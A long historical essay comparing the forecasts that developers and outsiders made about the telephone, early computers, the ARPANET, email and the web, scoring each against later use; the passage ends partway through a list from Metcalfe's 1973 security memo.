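The idea did get a serious trial in Budapest, where the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in 1893. Subscribers could hear news, stock prices, sports reports and parliamentary proceedings during the day, and plays, concerts and lectures in the evening. The service gained more than six thousand subscribers. Some could attach a phonograph that started recording at the first sound on the wire, so they could listen to the news later.

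Six thousand subscribers in one city was a respectable business, but it was tiny compared with the conversational telephone. By 1900 the Bell system alone had nearly 600,000 telephones in the United States. Radio then ended the experiment, because it could reach any number of homes without a wire to each. The people who forecast telephone broadcasting had therefore judged the demand quite well, but they failed to foresee that a different invention would meet it. Puskas counts as an outsider in the scoring, since he was finding a new use for a technology that other people had built and sold.

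### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

Bell's letter is weak evidence about developers in general because people quote it for having come true. This is selection bias again, this time in the developer's favour. The remedy is to collect all the forecasts one can find, including the dull and failed ones, and then see who did well. Pool did this at MIT for the telephone, beginning with the seminars that marked its centenary in 1976. He and his colleagues looked for statements about the telephone's social effects made between 1876 and the Second World War by developers, journalists, historians and social scientists, and asked in hindsight which had been good, which had gone wrong and why. He published the results in a chapter in 1977 and at greater length in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

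Elon University lists many of the predictions that Pool recorded, in an extract from a 2005 book by Janna Quitney Anderson. They range very widely:

- On work and cities, people expected the telephone to help doctors, firemen and journalists, create new jobs, take business from the post office, and let people move out of cities and work more flexibly.
- On politics, they expected it to strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, change how armies fought and bring about world peace.
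- On private life, they expected it to reduce loneliness, build new communities, damage the art of writing and add new words to the language.
- On crime, some expected it to help the police and others expected it to help criminals.

Some of these predictions are easy to judge. Firemen and doctors did come to depend on the telephone, and it created a large new occupation, the switchboard operator, but it did not bring world peace. Most of the others are harder to judge because the telephone had opposing effects. It made it easier for families to move to the suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical, since without it a tall office building would have needed most of its space for lifts to carry messenger boys. There is therefore evidence both for the prediction that the telephone would spread cities out and for the prediction that it would make them denser.

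Pool's comparison between developers and outsiders is clearest in the forecasts about crime. Many writers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, because the police could summon help and pass on descriptions faster than a thief could run. But criminals could use telephones too, as the other entry in the list suggests. Pool found that these predictions came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement.

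The developers deserve some credit for saying nothing about crime, but perhaps less than it appears, because they did not forecast that crime would continue. A developer who predicts only what affects the business will make fewer foolish claims than a reformer who predicts the future of society, but will also have less to say about harm. Bell's letter to his father mentions no misuse. Others worried a good deal about privacy, and operators and neighbours on shared lines did listen in on calls.

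The telephone's developers could be as unrealistic as anyone about its effects on society. In 1891 John J. Carty, who became AT&T's chief engineer, thought wireless telephony was an interesting possibility, which was a good forecast of what the technology could do. Despite his knowledge of the equipment, he was badly wrong about its social effects. He expected a world telephone system to give humanity a common language, or a common understanding of languages, and join everyone "into one brotherhood".

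Outsiders also misjudged the telephone. William Preece of the British Post Office said in 1878 that America needed it more than Britain, which had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His reasoning about the cost of servants was sound, but he assumed that the telephone would only replace notes carried by messengers, and overlooked conversations for which nobody would have sent a messenger.

Pool warned readers not to be too harsh on forecasters and called "aft-casts almost as hard as forecasts". He was most disturbed by how little historians and social scientists had written about the telephone's effects, even in retrospect. Without that work, a scorer often can't tell whether a forecast came true. Forecasts of use are somewhat easier to check than forecasts of effects, because someone can listen to calls and count the uses.

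### Scoring Bell and the managers

The main use here means the most common purpose of calls made from homes in 1909, which the Seattle survey found was socializing. Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for the whole network. By revenue, the main use in 1909 would very likely have been business, and the managers' predictions would look much more accurate.

| Test | Bell, 1876–78 | Managers, about 1880–1920 |
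|---|---|---|
| Named sociable conversation | Yes | Yes, as a nuisance |
| Ranked it first | No result | No |
| Designed or sold the product for it | Partly | No |

Bell gets no result for ranking because his letter mentions only one use. His prospectus put business customers first, but only for the time being, and he did not say what people would eventually use the grand system for most. He gets a "partly" on the last test because the instrument he designed carried a recognisable human voice and Hubbard offered it at a social rate, though Bell left the business before it had many customers.

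The managers get a "yes" for naming the main use because they must have known about it to ask their customers to give it up. Their mistake was to treat it as a waste of a valuable machine, which they did for some forty years despite the evidence from their own switchboards. This fits the view that developers tend to know about the main use and misjudge its importance, but not the stronger claim that they fail to see it at all.

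The telephone therefore counts as a success in a list of inventors' predictions, because of Bell, and as a failure in a list of companies' marketing plans, because of AT&T. Both results are accurate, so anyone counting cases has to decide beforehand which kind of developer to count, or enter the telephone twice.

Bell may also have had the easier task. He predicted in one sentence what people would want, with no date and nothing at stake. The managers had to decide what to sell the following year, at a price few households could afford, so it was sensible to start with business. But they kept discouraging conversation after prices had fallen and millions of homes had telephones, which is hard to defend. Bell had spent his working life teaching people to speak, and his mother was partly deaf, which may be why he thought so readily of conversation between friends. The managers came from the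 telegraph and the mails, where people paid to send messages and kept them short.

Controlling the product didn't make the managers' forecast accurate either. They set the prices, wrote the advertisements and in some places cut off long calls, but customers kept using the telephone to gossip.

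## What the computer's developers expected

The people who built the first computers disagreed about what computers were for. Several of them stated their views publicly within a few years of each other, so they are easier to compare than Bell and the telephone managers. Howard Aiken, an applied mathematician at Harvard, wanted a machine to solve equations. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the team that built the electronic computer ENIAC, founded a company to sell computers to census officials and insurers as well as scientists. All three understood how computers worked about as well as anyone at the time, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain the disagreement.

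Judged by the number of computers installed in the early 1960s, the main use of these early machines was keeping records for businesses and governments. IBM installed nineteen of its 701s, the scientific machine whose orders had surprised Watson Jr., and more than 10,000 of the 1401, an office computer it announced in 1959. *Reckoners*, a history of the first computers (Ceruzzi, 1983), likewise attributes the computer's effect on modern life less to arithmetic than to its ability to sort and handle large amounts of data. Judged by spending in 1950, however, the main use was probably military calculation, since the armed services largely financed the computer's development after the war, according to *Military Roots*.

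### Aiken and the department store

Aiken made his best-known remark in a lecture in the mid-1950s. He said that if the basic logic of a machine designed for the numerical solution of differential equations turned out to coincide with that of a machine designed to make out bills for a department store, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Cook (2021), in *Differential Equations and Department Stores*, dates the remark to 1955, and Ceruzzi dates it to 1956. The dates probably differ because the lecture appeared in print a year after Aiken gave it.

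People quote Aiken's remark as a blunder because the mathematician Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that one general-purpose machine could do the work of any other, given the right instructions. Copeland (2004) argues in *Unfair to Aiken* that they have overlooked the context. In the part of Copeland's account that Cook reproduces, Aiken was discussing what sort of machine suits each job. A scientific problem involves little data and a great deal of processing, while a billing department has a great deal of data and does little to each item. Aiken was saying that a machine built for scientific work would be a poor buy for billing, which is compatible with Turing's proof.

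His own first computer, the Harvard Mark I of 1944, shows what he meant. One early set of tables contained over 70,000 eighteen-digit numbers and took the equivalent of 45 days to compute, or a little under a minute per number. Nearly all of that time went on arithmetic. A customer's bill might need only three additions, which would take one second in total, before the machine had to find the next customer's record. The Mark I had 72 registers for numbers that changed during a calculation, too few to hold the accounts of a store's 50,000 customers, so billing them would have consisted mostly of reading and printing.

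For years, manufacturers agreed with Aiken that science and business needed different computers. IBM sold the 701 for science and the 702 for business, and it kept separate product lines until 1964, when it announced the System/360, a single family of computers meant to serve both. Invention & Technology's *Father Of The Computer Age* notes that two of the System/360's chief designers had been Aiken's students.

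But the remark was too pessimistic as a forecast of use, even in 1955. Eckert and Mauchly's UNIVAC was already running weapons calculations at the Livermore laboratory and a payroll at General Electric's appliance works in Kentucky. Both customers had bought the same model, although it may not have been ideal for either job.

While working on his doctoral thesis in the 1930s, Aiken ran into equations that he could solve only by adding up thousands of small products on a desk calculator. In 1937 he proposed a machine to do this. IBM built it largely from parts of its accounting machines, although Aiken asked for 23-digit numbers and office equipment handled only eight to ten digits. According to *Bessie*, Ceruzzi's chapter on the Mark I, IBM head Thomas Watson Sr. did not believe that scientific work would ever replace business data processing as his company's livelihood. Watson, whom people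 mock for a forecast of five computers, was right about which kind of work would pay, even if he was thinking of punched cards.

Aiken was also right about his own machine. After some secret war work, the Mark I mostly printed tables of Bessel functions, which engineers use to describe vibrations such as those of a drumhead. It was still in use in 1959.

Two more pieces of evidence suggest that Aiken saw uses for computers beyond mathematics. *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (Cohen, 1998) confirms that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough, but finds that he meant for a special kind of use, not for the whole United States. Invention & Technology also credits him with starting work on computer billing and accounting for electricity and gas companies. He had spent more than a decade in the power industry before he went to Harvard, so he knew the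 work of a utility's billing department.

### Eckert and Mauchly's customers

Mauchly was looking for office uses for computers before he had finished the ENIAC, which the US Army wanted to calculate the paths of shells. During the project he met US Census Bureau officials to discuss civilian uses, according to the bureau's *UNIVAC I*. In March 1946, weeks after the ENIAC's public unveiling, he and Eckert left the University of Pennsylvania and wrote a business plan, *Outline of Plans for Development of Electronic Computers* (1946). It proposed a "multi-purpose rapid computing machine of moderate cost" for both science and business.

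That September they accepted a contract from the National Bureau of Standards to design a machine suitable for general mathematics and for preparing census reports. This was more or less the pairing that would have amazed Aiken, nine years before he said so. Norberg, in *New Engineering Companies and the Evolution of The United States Computer Industry*, describes four other contacts from 1946 and 1947 that led to contracts. One was with the Army Air Forces, and the rest were with private companies:

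- Northrop, an aircraft maker, wanted a small computer to test a method of navigation for a missile.
- A. C. Nielsen, a market research company, received a proposal for "electronic statistical machines".
- Prudential, an insurer, received a plan for premium billing, mortality studies and group insurance.

The Prudential plan shows how the forecast came about. Edmund Berkeley, an employee of the insurer, had already surveyed the field and concluded that only a general-purpose digital machine could handle Prudential's problems. For each of the three jobs, Eckert and Mauchly then worked out how the machine would do it, how many people it would take, and what it would cost to move the company's punched cards onto magnetic tape. Prudential's staff visited to discuss how to code the problems. Norberg points out that this work took time away from designing the machine, but he thinks the customers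 greatly improved it. They supplied the kind of local knowledge that von Hippel calls sticky.

By 1948 the Eckert-Mauchly Computer Corporation had a brochure for the UNIVAC. The company opened it by asking whether the reader's problem was the tedious record-keeping of commerce or the intricate mathematics of science, and offered the same machine for both. It listed air traffic control, census tabulation, market research, insurance records, aerodynamic design, oil prospecting, searches of the chemical literature and economic planning. Like Edison's list, this one makes the naming test easy to pass. The contracts are stronger evidence, because the company was shaping the product for the customers who signed them before it wrote the brochure.

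The brochure also shows that Rosenberg overgeneralised when he wrote that in 1949 the computer "was thought to be" useful only for rapid calculation in a few research or data-processing settings. Many people did think so, but the country's first computer company had been telling customers otherwise for at least a year, and some had signed contracts.

Eckert and Mauchly underestimated the price of their computers. In 1946 they expected to sell a computer for between $5,000 and $30,000, according to History of Information's *Eckert & Mauchly Found Electronic Control Co*. A year later they quoted Prudential $373,500 for machinery, though a plan to share development costs might have halved it. They should have known better after the ENIAC. According to the encyclopedia entry *J. Presper Eckert*, the ENIAC plan called for about 5,000 vacuum tubes and $150,000, but the finished machine had 18,000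 tubes and cost $400,000. The brochure advertised a UNIVAC with about 1,500 tubes, but the machine they delivered had more than 5,000. Both machines ended up with about three and a half times as many tubes as planned.

The mistake about cost hurt the company. Its founders estimated that development would cost at least $413,000, but they began with $75,000 from the Bureau of Standards. They delivered Northrop's computer a year late. They did not deliver the first UNIVAC until 1951, after Remington Rand, an office-machine company, had bought them out. The Census Bureau used the UNIVAC for part of the 1950 population census and all of the 1954 economic census, and later bought a second one.

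### Why a few machines seemed enough

Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematical physicist who had built mechanical equation-solvers in the 1930s, reportedly thought that Britain needed three or four computers. In the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, he counted one in Cambridge, one in Manchester and one at the National Physical Laboratory in 1950, and added, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all." Aldermary, a personal website, reprints another version, in which Hartree told Vivian Bowden, whom the manufacturer Ferranti had hired to sell computers, that the three machines then under construction could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Bowden published the story in 1970, and in his telling Hartree also said that nobody else could afford a computer and that only professional mathematicians could be trusted with one.

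Both versions were written down later, but Bowden at least heard the remark himself, and the two agree on the substance, so Hartree probably said something like it. What he meant is less clear, because he had already helped to start the first business computer. Lyons, a company best known for its tea shops, had become interested in using a computer for office work. The Centre for Computing History's *Douglas Hartree* describes how Hartree invited Lyons's representatives to Cambridge, where they met the builders of the university's computer. Lyons then built its own version, LEO, and used it to run its business from 1951.

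Hartree also thought computers were important. The biographical entry *Douglas Hartree* quotes his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, in which he mentioned economic, medical and sociological problems that nobody could study because they required too much computing. He also told an interviewer that the implications of a planned British computer were too vast to conceive, since it would make one field of activity a thousand times faster.

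That thousandfold figure may explain the small estimate. If one computer does the work of a thousand people with desk calculators, three do the work of three thousand, and Britain probably didn't have many more people than that doing scientific calculations. Hartree's reasoning wrongly assumed that the amount of calculation would stay the same when its price collapsed, and that computers would be used only for calculation. Lyons had given him good reason to doubt the second assumption, because it wanted help with its payroll and its cake business.

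In a 1986 essay, *An Unforeseen Revolution*, Ceruzzi gave three reasons why so many pioneers expected so few computers. They thought the machines were fragile and unreliable, they worked for institutions that had mostly scientific and military problems, and hardly anyone yet understood how people would get a computer to do useful work.

The worry about reliability was sensible. If vacuum tubes last 10,000 hours on average, a radio with five tubes will lose one about every 2,000 hours, but a machine with 18,000 will lose one every 33 minutes. Eckert made the ENIAC much more reliable than this by running its tubes well below their rated voltage. Still, it filled a large room and needed constant attention, and no department store would have wanted one. George Stibitz, who had built computers out of telephone relays at Bell Laboratories, advised the Bureau of Standards to begin with research,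 followed by tests of the components, before ordering a finished machine.

Rosenberg defends the low estimates as about right for the computer as it existed just after the war, and says the forecasters failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable it would become. This excuses outsiders more than builders, because Eckert and Mauchly were already designing a machine in 1948 with a twelfth as many tubes as the ENIAC. The finished machine, the UNIVAC, had far more tubes than they planned, but still fewer than a third of the ENIAC's.

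Programming was the least understood of the three. To give the ENIAC a new problem, its operators had to rewire it, which could take days. Later designs stored instructions in the same memory as data, so operators could change jobs by loading a different tape. In *To the First Generation*, Ceruzzi describes how builders discussing this stored-program principle after 1946 gradually came to see the computer as a machine for processing anything they could put into code, including names and addresses. He stresses that this was not at all obvious in 1946, when every computing machine known to the public did arithmetic. Aiken consistently opposed storing instructions and data together, which probably made it harder for him to imagine one machine both solving equations and preparing bills.

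Even the enthusiasts underestimated how much work programming would take. The UNIVAC brochure called the instruction code "simple and natural", with the letter A for addition and M for multiplication, and said customers would have to prepare the instructions for each type of job only once. But offices kept changing the jobs they ran, and programming became a profession.

Some later recollections make the demand sound more obvious than it was. The mathematician Herman Goldstine, who had worked on the ENIAC, showed hindsight bias when he later took the crowded computing conferences of the late 1940s as a sign that everyone could see a large hidden need for computers. Ceruzzi observes that Goldstine wrote this twenty-five years later, when computers were cheap and almost everywhere.

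### The personal computer

Apple presented the Apple II in 1977 as a home computer. Its advertisement showed a man at a kitchen table with a stock chart on his screen, and suggested using the machine for household finances, recipes, biorhythms and controlling the home. Ken Olsen at least partly dismissed much the same domestic uses that year, and few people bought a computer to store recipes.

VisiCalc, the program that brought the Apple II into offices, came from outside Apple. Dan Bricklin, a business student, and Bob Frankston, a programmer, released it in 1979. It was the first spreadsheet for a personal computer, and it recalculated a whole table of figures whenever the user changed one of them. Managers who had been redoing budgets by hand bought an Apple II to run it. Apple deserves some credit for designing the machine so that other people could write programs for it, but it had not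 publicly predicted the spreadsheet.

When IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981, "for business, school and home", it offered VisiCalc, a word processor, accounting programs and an adventure game from the first day. People did use personal computers for these purposes over the next few years, with spreadsheets and word processing leading in offices and games prominent at home. But this is weak evidence of foresight, because other companies' personal computers were already on sale and IBM could learn what people used them for by visiting a computer shop.

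In 1984 only about 8% of American households had a computer. Steve Jobs, a founder of Apple, was fairly frank about the reason in an interview that Playboy published in February 1985. He said people bought a home computer mainly to do office work there or to run educational software. In the extract printed in Macmillan's *Thinking Like a Historian*, a textbook exercise, the interviewer asked what would change. Jobs replied that the most compelling reason for most people to buy a home computer would be "to link it into a nationwide communications network", and compared this to the telephone.

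This is one of the best forecasts by any computer maker. Jobs named one use, ranked it first and said who it would apply to, about ten years before the forecast came true. But he gave no date, and Apple wasn't building for that use. The Macintosh of the time could use a modem, but buyers had to get one separately and find somebody to connect to.

### Licklider and Kay

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at an engineering firm near Boston, described personal computing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960, well before anyone could buy a personal computer. He had recorded his own working time and found that about 85% of what he called thinking was spent getting ready to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting data into comparable form. He wanted a computer to do those chores while he watched and changed his mind. This was an unusual idea of what a computer was for, because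 most users then handed in a stack of cards and came back later for a printout.

Licklider believed that a large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to think with, so he expected many people to share each one. Within 10 to 15 years, he thought, they might be using "thinking centers" that worked rather like libraries, connected to one another by fast lines. Sharing did come, partly because from 1962 he ran a Pentagon office that paid for it. He was right about how people would want to use computers but, like Hartree, he did not expect them to become cheap enough for everyone to have one. (His 1968 paper with Robert Taylor, on computers as a means of communication, belongs to the history of the internet.)

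In his 1972 paper *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*, Alan Kay of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described a portable computer the size of a notebook that he hoped might sell for about $500. Five years later, he and Adele Goldberg imagined it holding letters, recipes, records, drawings and musical scores. Kay predicted the hardware well but was less accurate about its users. He put children first and expected people to learn by programming the computer themselves, but most buyers wanted to run programs written by others.

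### Who warned about records

The UNIVAC brochure advertises the features that later alarmed people but doesn't mention misuse. The company wrote that large volumes of records would take up little space on tape and that customers could keep them indefinitely. Its first buyers included a census bureau, and its prospective buyers included an insurer, both of which hold personal details on millions of people.

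Most of the people who drew public attention to the computer's threat to privacy came from outside computing. The public argument began in the United States in the mid-1960s, when government advisers proposed a national data center to combine statistical records from separate federal agencies. The proposal's supporters were mainly economists who wanted better data. In July 1966 a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on the computer and the invasion of privacy, where the journalist Vance Packard and the law professor Charles Reich were among the witnesses who objected. Alan Westin, also a law professor, wrote the fullest early study, *Privacy and Freedom* (1967).

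Some developers did join them. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had designed a communications network to survive a nuclear attack, told the same subcommittee that many separate computer systems could endanger privacy if someone connected them, with or without a central data bank. His RAND colleague Willis Ware, who had helped build one of the first stored-program computers, raised the problem with engineers at a conference in 1967 and later chaired the government committee whose report shaped the Privacy Act of 1974.

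Baran's warning has held up better than most of the others. Congress never approved the national data center, but agencies and companies built up large files anyway and exchanged them. A critic who feared one enormous government computer could have stopped worrying in 1968, though the danger Baran described remained. He understood the danger better because he knew how easily computers could be joined. However, he gave his warning nearly twenty years after the UNIVAC brochure, and he wasn't selling computers.

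### Scoring the builders

In the first three rows below, the main use is business and government record-keeping in the early 1960s. For Licklider, Kay and Apple, it is writing and calculating in offices in the mid-1980s, measured by time spent on personal computers at work. For Jobs, it is going online from home in about 2000.

| Developer | Named | Ranked first | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken, 1937–55 | Yes, for other machines | No | No |
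| Eckert and Mauchly, 1946–48 | Yes | No result | Yes |
| Hartree, 1946–50 | Partly | No result | No |
| Licklider, 1960 | Partly | No result | Partly |
| Kay, 1972–77 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Apple, 1977 | No | No | Partly |
| Jobs, 1985 | Yes | Yes | No |

Several of these ratings could have gone the other way. Eckert and Mauchly get no result for ranking because they offered the UNIVAC for science and business on equal terms. Hartree hardly counts as a developer of digital computers, and is rated "partly" because he helped Lyons. Only Apple fails to name the main use, and a longer search through its early brochures might well change that rating. The common mistake was about cost. Eckert and Mauchly thought their first computers would cost far less than they did, while Hartree and Licklider thought later ones would stay expensive.

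Someone in 1948 could have seen that Eckert and Mauchly had a better forecast of how computers would be used than Aiken did. The Census Bureau, Nielsen and Prudential already spent heavily on sorting and tabulating records, and IBM had grown rich by renting them the machines. All three customers were willing to discuss contracts for a computer that didn't exist yet. It would have been much harder to predict that Eckert and Mauchly's company would run out of money.

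What customers already pay for is a good guide to how they will use a machine that does an old job faster. It would have failed for the telephone, because nobody was paying to gossip by telegraph. It would not have helped much with Jobs's forecast either, since few Americans in 1985 paid to go online. There was better evidence in France, where the state telephone company had given several hundred thousand households a small terminal called Minitel. It was meant chiefly to replace the printed directory, but many households were using it to chat.

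## What the builders of the internet and the web expected

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a computer network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began planning in 1966. ARPA was paying for expensive computers at universities and laboratories across the country, and it wanted researchers at one site to be able to use the machines at another. Within a few years of the first connection in 1969, researchers were using the network heavily for email.

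### A network for sharing computers

Robert Taylor, who by then ran Licklider's old ARPA office, needed three terminals at work to reach three different computers. History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET* quotes his recollection of asking ARPA's director for money in February 1966. He argued that a network would let experts in California and Massachusetts work together, and that the Pentagon would like a group of computers that could keep working when one failed, and he got roughly a million dollars after about 15 minutes.

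Taylor recruited Lawrence Roberts, an engineer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to manage the project. Roberts expected programs to call on one another, so that someone working on one computer could use another's software or processing time. In *The ARPA Network*, he and his assistant Barry Wessler estimated future traffic from hardware sharing, which they considered "probably the first activity within the network".

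Most users wanted something simpler. According to History of Computer Communications' *Early Surprises*, they logged in to a distant computer from a terminal. This was still sharing, and it saved money. In *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (1995), a retrospective written in the mid-1980s, Roberts reports surveying users in 1973 and calculating that their computing would have cost three times as much without the network. Traffic also outgrew his 1967 plan, which allowed for 35 computers exchanging 500,000 packets (short blocks of data) a day. By September 1973, 45 computers were exchanging 2.9 million a day.

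So the ARPANET did what ARPA had paid for. Microcomputers later removed most of the saving, and Roberts called the benefit "mainly historical".

### Electronic mail

In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the firm that built the network's switching computers, wrote a mail program that nobody at ARPA had ordered. He combined a program for leaving notes on one machine with another for copying files between machines, and used the @ sign to separate the recipient's name from the computer's. *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022) records that BBN distributed the program early in 1972. That July, Roberts wrote software for sorting and saving messages because ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, had asked for it. In the same month, *Resource Sharing Computer Communication Networks* (Kahn, 1972) still presented the network as a way to share databases, programs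 and hardware.

Roberts presented his original plan for the ARPANET at a symposium in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in October 1967. He listed a message service among the uses of a network, but added that it was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers", and he built nothing for mail until his boss wanted it. Histories often say that the plan dismissed mail as unimportant, which is nearly right, though he had at least considered it. In his retrospective, Roberts listed the message service second of five reasons for building the network and left out the remark. Feinler and Vittal cite the retrospective for their entry saying that the plan offered email as one rationale for the ARPANET. Their entry makes Roberts seem more far-sighted than he was.

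The claim that a 1973 study found mail to be three quarters of ARPANET traffic is less well supported. Hafner and Lyon (2009), in *Email History*, write that Lukasik commissioned the study. In a 2011 article, Lukasik dated it to 1974 and credited MITRE, a research organisation. Haigh (2020), in *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*, asked fellow historians where the number came from and received several retellings but no study. He worried that Wikipedia and history books would cite each other for it. Someone had asked the same question on an internet history mailing list in 2004, after finding only traffic statistics that didn't separate mail from everything else. Crocker (2004), in *questions on arpanet*, replied that the impact of such tools had been "tremendous" but gave no percentage.

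Mail's share also depends on what one counts. Remote login looks large in a count of packets because a person logged in to a distant computer sends many nearly empty ones. Dave Crocker, Vint Cerf and Dan Lynch, who all worked on the early network, told Haigh that mail probably made up most of the data by the end of 1973, but perhaps not most of the packets. Robert Kahn of BBN, however, recalled that other activities probably moved more data, although mail led in the number of things people did. By number of actions, mail was very likely the ARPANET's main use by 1974, but the 75% figure needs a caveat.

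ARPA officials had a reason to keep quiet about mail. In an interview that one of Haigh's correspondents quoted, Lukasik recalled that Defense Department auditors had reprimanded ARPA for building a communication system, because that was another agency's job. Anyone seeking funding for a network in 1967 would have been wise to describe it as a way to save money on computers. This may partly explain Roberts's wording, though by his own account he did expect most of the communication to be between computers.

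### Licklider and Taylor's online communities

Six months after Roberts played down messages, his boss, Taylor, co-wrote a paper predicting that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face (*The Computer as a Communication Device*, Licklider and Taylor, 1968). The evidence was one meeting, at which about twenty people sat in the same room and followed each speaker's notes on shared screens. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did a week's work in two days, but the participants were enthusiasts and there was no ordinary meeting for comparison.

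In "The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor made a forecast that was much better than their evidence for it. They expected online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", and thought people would be happier choosing their company that way. They described online encyclopedias, tax advice and event listings. They also expected each user to have a software assistant, OLIVER, that would record what its owner read and bought and who the owner's friends were.

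In 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor allowed for falling prices, which Licklider had largely failed to do in 1960. They estimated that an online link between Boston and Washington would cost $16 an hour, about the same as flying there for the day, counting the traveller's time. They expected the largest part of the bill, $5 an hour for processing, to drop below 65 cents within six years. They still assumed that everyone would share large computers.

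Licklider and Taylor were less accurate about the form that communication would take. They wrote that people would link their files to those of their colleagues instead of sending letters, and that passing messages along was not the function they had in mind. Tomlinson's mail did pass messages along, in the format of an office memo, with lines for the sender, the recipient and the subject. Shared documents and video meetings, which are closer to what Licklider and Taylor described, became common decades later. They ranked communication first, and Taylor had funded a network that could carry it, but they only partly predicted mail.

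By the late 1970s, network builders who used mail every day could forecast from experience. Two of them wrote in 1976 that message services had "enormous potential" to change communication in every sector of society (reproduced in Living Internet). BBN's 1978 final report on the ARPANET predicted that network mail would "sweep the country", which it did after a long delay. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, recalls that technical experts in the late 1970s expected email to beat the fax machine easily because it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text, but businesses bought fax machines.

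### Baran's thirty services for the home

Paul Baran had worked out much of the theory behind networks like the ARPANET. In 1970 he carried out a questionnaire survey on the demand for thirty two-way electronic services that households might buy. *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) gives his estimate that the industry would start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year.

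Institute for the Future's *Forecasting the Internet* credits Baran with predicting online shopping, banking and news in 1971. His list of thirty services also included films from a video library, restaurant information and paid work from home. Baran co-founded the institute, so it is not a neutral judge, but the descriptions are detailed and most of the services now exist. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) likewise picked out favourites from the list, which makes the forecaster look good.

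According to Feinler and Vittal, Baran expected household mail and mass advertising mail to bring in up to $707 million a year by 1989. If his $20 billion estimate for the industry refers to roughly the same date, mail would have made up about 3.5% of it. Like Roberts, Baran named mail as a use but ranked it well below other uses. His dates were also too early, since hardly any American home had a two-way broadband connection in 1989.

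Elton distrusted the two usual ways of making such forecasts, which were asking experts and surveying potential users. He wrote that experts in a new service may have an interest in its growth, and that there was no evidence that surveys had "any value at all". He gave videotex, of which Minitel was the French version, as an example of a service whose planners had misread its users. The planners had expected people to read published information, not to write to each other.

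### Berners-Lee's proposal

In March 1989, Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, proposed what became the web. His document, *Information Management: A Proposal*, was about keeping track of information at CERN. People typically stayed there for two years and took their knowledge with them when they left. Berners-Lee listed questions that their successors struggled to answer, such as who wrote a piece of code, where a module was used and which documents referred to a given document.

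He proposed storing the laboratory's information as hypertext, which is text with links to other text. The system had to work across different kinds of computer and without central control, so that a group could add its own material without asking anyone. The uses he named were project documentation, document retrieval and a register of people's skills. He thought two people could do the first phase in six to twelve months.

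He didn't mention shopping, advertising or chatting with friends. The omission is weak evidence of what he expected, because he was asking the managers of a physics laboratory for staff. In 1989 the rules of the networks that made up the internet also largely excluded business use; Feinler and Vittal date permission for commercial use to December 1991. But he described CERN as "a model in miniature" of the world in a few years' time, so he plainly thought other people would have the same problem.

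In a second proposal, in November 1990, he and his colleague Robert Cailliau gave the system the name WorldWideWeb. They also listed things the project would not do, including research into "fancy multimedia facilities such as sound and video". Video made up about two thirds of internet traffic in 2022, according to the network equipment company Sandvine. By bytes, therefore, Berners-Lee missed the main use and explicitly declined to build for it. By visits he did very well. The most visited website has for years been Google's search engine, and people go there to look things up, which is what he wanted physicists to be able to do. (A search engine also depends on having a great many linked pages to search, and he supplied the links.)

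### What other people expected in the early 1990s

Elon University and the Pew Internet Project have collected more than 4,000 predictions about the internet made between 1990 and 1995. Each record lists the speaker, the topic and the publication. Many of the predictions are about which device would bring interactive services into the home.

According to Elon University, the research company Forrester concluded in 1995 that interactive television would cost at least $1,700 per home and that the personal computer and "the Net" would win. Elon University also quotes Ed Horowitz, an executive at the media company Viacom, who that year expected the television set to matter more and thought interactive services might develop out of networked games. Forrester was right for the next decade, but streaming later brought the internet to the television set.

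In a book published in 1995, one contributor hoped the internet would produce a better-informed democracy but feared that home shopping and a choice of 10,000 films would take up everyone's attention. Elon University classifies this under information infrastructure, but it was a forecast of use, and a good one. In another of the records, researchers asked households to rate a list of possible services. Films and television shows on demand consistently came out near the top, while people found electronic catalogues hard to grasp. This partly addresses Elton's complaint about surveys. The respondents were poor judges of shopping but were right about video, although it needed broadband and about another fifteen years to become the largest source of traffic.

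In *Why Predictions Matter*, an extract from her book on the collection, Anderson observes that many forecasters hope to make a profit. In another extract, published by Elon University, she compares the internet predictions with those Pool gathered about the telephone and finds that they match almost exactly. Some of the resemblance must come from how broad the subjects are, since nearly any communication technology could affect democracy, loneliness or the post office. Neither extract compares the predictions of the internet's builders with those of journalists, politicians and other speakers, as Pool's study did for the telephone. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison since, although the records name the speakers and would make one possible.

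Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, was a much better forecaster in 1973 than in 1995. In a December 1995 magazine column, he predicted that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" during 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended the column with water and swallowed it in front of an audience.

### Early warnings about abuse

In 1971 Bob Thomas of BBN, one of the ARPANET's builders, wrote Creeper, the first program to copy itself from one computer to another across the network. It displayed a message daring people to catch it, and Tomlinson then wrote Reaper to find and delete it. Creeper did no harm, but it showed the builders that a program could spread across the network.

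Metcalfe's warning came on 27 December 1973, in RFC 602. RFCs, or "requests for comments", are the numbered memos in which the network's engineers discussed its rules. Metcalfe gave three reasons why the ARPANET was open to intruders:

- Many people chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their initials or the name of their computer spelled backwards.
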